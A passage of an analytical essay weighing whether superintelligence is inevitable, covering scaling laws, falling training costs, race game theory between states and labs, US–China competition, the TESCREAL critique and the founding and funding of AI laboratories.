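No one can tell from a lower loss which abilities a model will gain. Branwen points out that a model which always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" scores less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses, so a large difference in competence can barely change the loss. In a later comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, he suggests that the smooth curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of skills that each improve in jumps, so researchers can predict the average but not the next jump.

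*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of general ability. Its central estimate is that ten times the training computation adds about 0.39 points to a model's score. For comparison, GPT-5 scores about 1.05 points higher than GPT-4. A model's score on this scale predicts most of its benchmark results fairly well, although Anthropic's models do better than predicted at coding and worse at tasks with images. This is decent evidence that scaling language models improves them at many kinds of task, whereas scaling chess computers improved only their chess. However, the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and cover only part of what people do at work.

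In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that training computation explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. The computation used to train the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over that period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field contributed only a 7.5-fold gain.

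But the last frontier model in their analysis, GPT-4.5, ranks on Ho and colleagues' scale below o1-mini, an earlier and smaller OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. On the same scale, frontier progress roughly doubled in speed from April 2024, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. So recent progress needed a new training method as well as larger runs. The new method probably also improves with more computation, as a believer in scaling could reply, but the scaling laws of 2020 didn't predict it.

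### The argument from falling cost

Whether superintelligence is inevitable depends more on what it will cost to repeat the largest training run later than on how large that run is. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware and better algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If training costs also fall fourfold a year, a run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million next year and about $100,000 in five years. A government that bans such runs at a handful of rich companies would by then have to police university departments and well-off hobbyists too.

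Nobody knows what the first superintelligence would cost to train. If it would cost $1 trillion today, then at the same rate of decline it would cost about $1 billion in five years and $1 million in ten. A high starting cost therefore delays the problem for a ban but doesn't remove it.

The answer changes a lot with the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers can't measure at all precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, from 231 language models, that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues put the fall at about sixfold a year, but their three model families give anything from no improvement to fiftyfold. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. (He works at the Machine Intelligence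 Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting frontier AI, and isn't the Barnett of Mechanize.) With chips improving 1.5-fold a year, these rates give very different prices:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Cost in five years of a run that costs $100 million today |
|---|---|
| None | $13 million |
| 2.7-fold (halving every 8.4 months) | $93,000 |
| 6-fold | $1,700 |
| 60-fold | 2 cents |

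The last row is a reason not to extrapolate the highest estimates over five years. The first two rows differ by a factor of about 140, so a regulator would face a different situation under each.

Algorithmic progress also doesn't happen at one rate for everybody. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computation the models needed. At small scale, these improvements explained less than a hundredfold gain, even with improvements from other people's studies added. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of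 the training run. In their experiments, that advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one.

Someone who repeats a $100 million run for $100,000 is working at a smaller scale, where the gains have been smaller, so the price would fall more slowly than in the simple calculation behind the falling-cost argument. But Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated from there.

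Evidence from released models suggests the opposite. Mertens and colleagues find that, among major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score on a broad test fell 50-fold in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. But some of these small models may owe their quality to larger ones, because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers. The computation counted for the small model doesn't include what was used to train the larger one. If so, a ban on the largest training runs would also slow progress in smaller models, at least for abilities they can't learn from existing models.

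*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason for caution. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected large runs. If a limit on computation forced them to work at small scale, they might learn to use small runs better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The falling cost of developing AI is a serious problem for any ban that covers only a few companies, but the decline depends on continued research and on people being able to buy chips. Peter Barnett accepts that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse and that governments would need to restrict some AI research to delay development by more than a few months. He still thinks restraint is possible now, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips and most of those chips are in relatively few large data centres.

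### Somebody has to approve the next run

A scaling law describes how a model improves if someone pays to scale it up. Branwen said in 2020 that this investment might not happen. "The limiting factor here is less hardware than human," he wrote. Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, budgets and staff to match GPT-3, but in his view they didn't believe in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, he could find no other model close to its size. This is a problem for the view that technical feasibility is enough, since only one of the several organisations that could have bet on scaling did so.

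Branwen's essay also contains the best reply. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb could be built at all, because scientists approach a problem quite differently once they know it has an answer. Rivals learned from GPT-3 that scaling worked, and by his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen considered it too successful for anyone to stop early. A shortage of people who believe in scaling can therefore delay the first demonstration without much affecting what follows.

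Even companies convinced that scaling leads to superintelligence have to fund it every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of computation in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, which would make the largest runs of 2030 roughly 3,000 times bigger. The computation a dollar buys grows only 1.5-fold a year, so spending per run would have to rise about 3.3-fold a year, unless developers train for longer or devote more of their existing chips to a single run. At that rate, the largest run would go from $100 million to about $40 billion in five years. By the 2020 formula, 3,000 times the computation lowers the loss by about a third. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, it adds about 1.3 times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A board could reasonably approve or refuse spending that much for that improvement.

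Ho and colleagues estimate that if boards refused to let training runs grow, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 points a year, a little over half the recent rate of 0.55. That estimate assumes that algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute, and Mertens and colleagues expect a larger slowdown. On either account, investors' decisions could move the date of superintelligence by years.

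People who run or advise the leading laboratories tend to be confident about the first claim and more careful about the second. Dario Amodei, who guided the 2020 scaling research and now heads Anthropic, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". In the same essay he asks companies to coordinate how fast they go, which would be pointless if he thought the pace was fixed. Genewein and colleagues, who include DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, think that effective compute could grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, but also that the current approach may equally reach its limits by then.

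### Whether scaling will plateau

Some early sceptical predictions have failed. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay from the GPT-3 period, predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI's systems had constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that a computer can check. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues judged the hardest benchmarks, including the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, to be well beyond the best models, though they suspected that their method overstated the difficulty. Nine months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

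The best-known remaining sceptics make different claims, and a high mathematics score doesn't refute all of them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). The recent results make that harder to believe, but mathematics is unusually well suited to training because a computer can check many answers and so provide endless feedback. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputes that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). He could be right about Astra, and a successor could still qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and compute. No result from 2026 can refute that forecast, and it is the strongest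 of the three objections to the claim that superintelligence will arrive soon, because scaling could work and still be unable to continue at this rate.

### Capability without a unified agent

Branwen thinks scale produces agency too. Human writing is full of people who make plans and carry them out, so a model that predicts it well must learn to imitate agents. He holds that a sufficiently accurate imitation of an agent is an agent. His example is SayCan, a robot controlled with the help of a language model. When asked for a can of Coke, it works out the steps, finds the can and often brings it back.

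SayCan is an AI agent but not a unified one, because a person chose its errand and its job ends when it delivers the can. A model that can imitate thousands of characters has no obvious single set of goals. Branwen answers that such a model can be seen as one agent that cares only about playing roles. He also quotes Janus, another writer on language models, who finds this view as unnatural as describing physics as an agent that cares only about obeying physical laws. Branwen accepts that it is an empirical question how much data, and what kind, would produce agency in a model.

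The most relevant measurements are of how long a task AI can finish, counted in the time a person would need. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues predict these lengths well, and a simple extrapolation suggests that by October 2028 AI could finish tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range from under 3 weeks to 30. A system with that ability would make a unified agent much easier to build. It could also finish a 17-week job that somebody assigned, report back and wait for the next one. Whether it acts as a unified agent or works job by job depends on what its developers reward in training, what it remembers between jobs, and what they allow it to do without asking, not on computation, data or parameters.

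## The view that competition removes the choice

On this view, developers and states could build superintelligence even if none of them wants it. It is enough that each fears another will build it first, even if they are all wrong about each other. A company's board might approve a training run it would prefer not to pay for because it expects a rival's board to approve one. A government that would like to ban such runs might allow them for the same reason.

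Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made this argument about states. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", as Quartz reported. He thought then that if companies in every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks companies to slow down together but still rejects abstaining. He writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first would happen if every country abstained and the second if only democracies did, so his warning depends on what authoritarian countries would do.

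President Trump cites competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he thought winning would help address the risks. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

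Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks doesn't think companies are trapped in the same way. He told the laboratories to slow down if their unreleased models scare them and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Sacks doesn't mention that a company that slows down alone may lose customers. But a government can legally require all of its companies to slow down, and nobody can impose the same requirement on the United States and China. The argument from competition is therefore stronger for states than for companies within one country.

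### Why racing teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

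Suppose that e = 1 and μ = 2, so that capability can make twice as much difference as dropping every precaution. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The case in which teams know nothing shows why the number of teams matters. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point adds half a point to its chance of winning, however many rivals it has. The cut can backfire only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. The cut therefore isn't worth making with two teams, but with five, every team keeps cutting until its safety is down to 40%.

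Information adds to the danger because the leader can see how close its rivals are. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If capability matters far more than shortcuts (μ = 10) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take dangerous shortcuts in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others. Lower enmity always reduces any risk there is. Halving it cuts the risk for the five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%.

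The model gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a large lead and then use part of it to improve safety. In the model, a larger lead does increase safety. But the model sets the lead by chance, whereas in reality China could respond to an American sprint by speeding up too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that his plan requires the United States to race ahead without provoking a preventive war, and then to care enough about safety to use the lead for it.

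No team in the model can stay out of the race. A team that chooses complete safety still tries to build the AI, only more slowly. Armstrong and colleagues explain why rivals might build superintelligence less carefully than any of them would like, but assume from the start that somebody will build it.

### When holding back makes sense

A simpler game allows for staying out. Two states each choose to slow down or race. If there is no catastrophe, they get these payoffs, with A's first:

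| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

With no risk of catastrophe, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that competition removes the choice usually have something like it in mind.

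Now suppose that any racing brings, with probability p, a catastrophe worth −10 to both. Racing alone is then worth

4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

This is less than 3 once p exceeds 1/14, or about 7%. Above that level, a state that expects its rival to slow down does best by slowing down too, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable. If both race, each gets 1 − 11p. A state that slows down while the other races gets −10p, because it loses the race and still faces the catastrophe. That is worse than racing for every p below 1.

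The problem has changed from a prisoner's dilemma into one of coordination and trust. Both states would rather slow down together, and each will race only if it thinks the other might. If r is the probability that the rival slows down, then slowing down is the better choice when

r > (1 − p) / 13p

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state has to be 69% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back itself. At 20% it has to be 31% sure, and at 50% only 8%.

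Mutual racing is this durable only because one racer is as dangerous as two in this game. If each project carried its own independent risk, a state that dropped out would remove some of the danger even if its rival carried on. With the same payoffs, slowing down would then be better whatever the rival did once the risk per project passed 1/11, or about 9%, and a leader who believed that wouldn't have to trust the rival to slow down too.

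The game also treats losing as worse than a draw. If a state valued losing at 1 instead of 0, it would gain nothing by joining a race that its rival had started. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes how bad losing would be, on the grounds that being authoritarian at home doesn't make a country a threat to others. That is a fair point about China today, but it is less reassuring about a government that has just acquired a decisive weapon.

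*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches the same trust problem by granting the premises of people who want to race. Suppose superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. A rival would then have good reason to attack another country's data centres before its project succeeded. Such a sudden advantage would also leave very little time to learn how to control the system. And the few people in charge of it would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, which could threaten the democracy the race was meant to defend.

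In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 if both race. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. This is why they think even verification that is far from perfect could be enough. But this optimistic result depends mostly on the gap between 10 and 2, which they chose. In another of their examples, Washington puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China would build one if America held back at 20%. If it considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it would build superintelligence anyway.

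Rival states are rarely level, and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), who include the campaigner against superintelligence Anthony Aguirre, examine what happens when one is ahead. They find that the temptation to race is greatest when two states are level. If one has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking. They also find that a pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on a rather loose reading of surveys of researchers, and concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

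All of these thresholds refer to the risk as leaders see it. If a state in the worked game puts the risk at 15%, it has to be 44% sure that its rival will hold back, which doesn't sound hopeless. But The Straits Times quotes Trump as saying that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". A leader who puts the risk below 7% is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and will race however much he trusts the other side. Evidence about the danger would do more to change his mind than a better treaty.

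### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The argument also needs a rival that would continue if others stopped. American officials name China, but its government has said little to suggest that it is pursuing superintelligence. Its main AI policy, AI Plus, is meant to spread AI through industry, and Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is far less than a crash programme. China's top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't made a concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state attempt at AGI. The lack of centralisation is better evidence than the documents, because a government can leave a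 secret aim out of a plan more easily than it can hide enormous data centres.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Alibaba is harder to dismiss, because its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites this as a reason not to pause. But this is still small compared with the hundreds of billions American companies are putting into data centres. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that scaling language models is the way to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks real AGI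 would need a body and experience of the physical world.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has let Nvidia ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In both countries, then, companies say they are aiming for superintelligence, while much of the government is more interested in getting AI widely used.

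The two countries clearly compete over AI, but they may be competing for something other than superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military from economic victory and compares the economic contest to securing oil. For Sacks, winning means the world runs on American technology. A country could win that contest with cheap, dependable AI tools. Katzke and Futerman think several superhuman but narrow systems might bring economic benefits similar to AGI's. They also think an AGI that spread gradually through the economy might give its inventor no lasting military lead.

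Rivals pursue whatever they believe will win. If they come to believe superintelligence will win, competition will make them hurry to build it. But competition doesn't explain why they should believe this, and it gives them a reason to build a unified agent only if they think one would beat a collection of supervised systems.

### Who talks of a race, and what a rival can verify

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, argues that Americans largely invented the race to superintelligence. In "The most dangerous fiction", a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China's part in it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

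Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives several examples. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, bought a full page in the Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang, now at Meta, calls the path to superintelligence "not inevitable".

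The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies, because it brings them government patronage. All this is good evidence that companies profit from talk of a race. It doesn't show whether China is racing, and Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who warn of a race have legitimate concerns.

Talk of a race may also help to start one. In the worked game, a Chinese leader who hears an American president promise to win has reason to lower his estimate of r, and may begin to race. American officials would then take this as proof that they had been right. There is some sign of this already. After the US government published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance, made life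 very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

People who want to race can accept all of this and still reply that nobody can verify what China intends, and that its intentions may change. A leadership that wants AI for its factories today could decide next year to pursue superintelligence with the same chips and engineers. Rendall and colleagues have a similar worry, that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The U.S. and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but a promise made there could be false or short-lived.

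The reply is right that China's present plans guarantee nothing, but the game doesn't require certainty. A state doesn't need to know what its rival privately wants if it can see whether the rival has begun a giant training run. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could see this, because on current methods a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres. However, an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that matter for security, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors would also have to avoid revealing how close the rivals are to each other, since Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

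Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses look nearly the same. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, which they expect to be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. That now looks like the weakest step in their argument, because OpenAI and Meta both say they are working towards superintelligence and also sell general AI models to ordinary customers. An inspector who found a very large training run would have trouble deciding whether it was for a product or a superintelligence. Governments could avoid the question by limiting the size of every run, but that would block some products too, and they would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

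## The view that superintelligence is the project of particular communities

Rivals race towards superintelligence only once they believe in it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres examine where that belief came from in "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements, and through them to the eugenics of a century ago. On this view, identifiable people chose and funded the goal of superintelligence, and they could have chosen a different one.

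### From eugenics to AGI

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan's critical essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* briefly defines the first three. Transhumanists want people to use technology to live indefinitely, gain new senses and think better. Extropians want to settle space and to create or become many kinds of posthuman mind. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Modern cosmists have much the same hopes. The rationalists are the online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

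*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) traces the pursuit of superintelligence back to eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging people with desirable traits to have children and preventing the "unfit" from doing so. A second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Globaia, a site that summarises the paper, dates the word to 1957. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised it, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to breed superior people became a wish to build a superior machine. They also point to the movements' preoccupation with IQ, discriminatory remarks by leading members, and admiration for Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and intelligence.

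They claim that these ideologies drive the race, partly through a few very rich people, but not that every AI engineer believes in them. According to Jaiswal, they name Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, the cryptocurrency founders Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, and the donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and say that together these men have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That total is a poor measure of spending on AGI, because effective altruists have given much of their money to causes such as malaria nets.

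A disreputable ancestor doesn't make an idea false. Galton also worked out the statistics of correlation and regression, and researchers who measure racial discrimination use both routinely. But the history does give people a reason to check whether an old assumption has survived. Eugenicists thought that one number could rank minds, and the idea of superintelligence depends on ranking minds too. For AI models, that assumption now has some support in the single scale of ability that Ho and colleagues devised. (This is a finding about software and tests, and it does nothing to rehabilitate what eugenicists did with IQ.)

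### An older goal, revived

People wanted human-level AI before most of these movements existed. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the summer workshop that gave the field its name, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that by 1961 McCarthy was arguing that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. A few years later the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves itself.

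Critics of superintelligence also disagree about where the idea came from. O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in Noema, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, starts with the Cold War. He thinks the RAND Corporation's nuclear strategists got people used to treating intelligence as pure calculation. Alan Turing then proposed judging a machine by its behaviour alone, and John von Neumann and Good added the idea of runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky's circle built a theory on this, Nick Bostrom made it respectable in 2014, and effective altruists supplied money and staff. If eugenics and nuclear strategy both led to the same idea, it probably wasn't peculiar to either tradition.

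Gebru and Torres can still defend the narrower claim that even if these communities didn't invent the goal, they may have sustained and funded it when few others would. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reports that the term "AGI" dates from 1997, when it distinguished general intelligence from the rule-based "expert systems" that worked only in narrow fields. Most developers then lost interest in general intelligence and turned to deep learning for particular tasks, until companies such as OpenAI revived the goal in the 2010s.

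### Who founded and paid for the laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and said they wanted to "solve intelligence". Legg's doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised and Thiel helped to fund. Thiel's venture fund became DeepMind's first large investor. Musk also invested, as did Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to work on AI risk. This case fits Gebru and Torres's account closely.

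OpenAI's founding also fits this view, though less neatly. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. (The email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.) The belief that AI was inevitable was thus one reason for starting the company. OpenAI's launch statement that December, which AI Now Institute quotes, said "It's hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society," and that the possible damage was equally hard to imagine. Musk, Altman and Thiel were among the donors who pledged US$1 billion, but so were Amazon Web Services and Infosys, which are ordinary technology companies.

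In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and funded mostly by Moskovitz, gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI. The foundation was worried about AGI, and it wrote on its grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, through which it hoped to influence how OpenAI handled risk. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million in donations from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so the grant was roughly a fifth of the total and made Open Philanthropy one of its main donors.

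Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it with other former OpenAI staff in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. The company said the money was for "more reliable, general AI systems", a more modest aim than OpenAI's. Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist donor, led a $580 million round in 2022. Daniela Amodei, who is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

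By 2024 the funding had changed so much that founders could announce the most extreme version of the goal and raise money for it from conventional investors. That June, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. Within three months they had raised $1 billion, mainly from venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen is on Gebru and Torres's list, but Sequoia is a conventional investor.

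The communities had also lost much of their control by then. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruist organisations. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and within days he was back and both women had left the board. O’Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." But if profit decided the outcome, superintelligence was no longer mainly the project of the people who first believed in it, and persuading them to give it up wouldn't necessarily stop the work.

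Companies with few of these ties, such as Meta and Alibaba, now pursue superintelligence too. Gebru and Torres can answer that people may serve an ideology they have never heard of, and that Meta and Alibaba took the goal from laboratories that believers founded. That is plausible as history, but it makes the claim hard to test in the present, because an executive who has never read any transhumanism would fit the theory as well as one who has. Although founding records show who started the laboratories, we can't tell from them whether somebody else would have started similar ones a few years later.

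### A system meant to do everything

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their historical claims. Engineers normally begin by stating what a system is for. A company selling software for reading chest X-rays can specify the disease, the patients, the type of scanner and the acceptable rate of error. It can then test the software on X-rays that meet the specification, and warn hospitals not to use it on children if it only tested adults. A company selling an AI model for any task has no such specification to test against. One customer may ask the model to read an X-ray, another to draft a contract, and a third for advice about a suicidal friend. In their paper, which Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres write that "one cannot design appropriate tests" for what such systems should and shouldn't do. They call the systems "unscoped and thus unsafe", and want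 researchers to build well-defined ones instead.

General AI differs from a computer's processor, which a defender could cite as another general machine, used for banking, games and heart monitors. A processor's makers can specify exactly what each instruction should do and check it, even though they don't know what programs people will run. No one has an equivalent specification for a large language model. A hospital could still make a general model safer for its own use by testing it for one job and forbidding the rest, but this works only while people control which jobs it gets. The objection to general AI is therefore strongest for a unified agent, which chooses its own jobs, and weaker for general AI that people deploy one tested use at a time.

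Some definitions of AGI would not help anyone test a system. According to AI Now Institute, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. An engineer could audit the profits but would not learn which tasks the system does safely.

The objection is about whether anyone *should* build such a system. It doesn't show that nobody will, since companies already sell general models that nobody can fully test. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues turn the objection into advice for AI researchers, asking them to set specific goals, accept that several approaches and goals are worthwhile, and bring in more disciplines and communities.

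Many researchers seem to agree. The best survey of their views is in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The association's president, Francesca Rossi, led the work, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). Twenty-four experienced researchers examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the respondents were academics and 53% were in North America.

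*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of those who answered thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also reports that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI, while 23% put AGI first.

The answer on priorities supports the view that AGI is the goal of a minority. But a minority may be enough to develop it. If the survey is representative, almost one researcher in four puts AGI first, and a laboratory can hire from that group. Only 19% of those who answered worked for companies, so the survey provides little evidence about the people who train frontier models.

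Researchers gave their forecast about scaling before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems in September 2026, and some may have changed their minds since. The question was also about current approaches, so someone can think that scaling alone will fail to produce AGI and still expect a new method to succeed.

### How a forecast can make itself true

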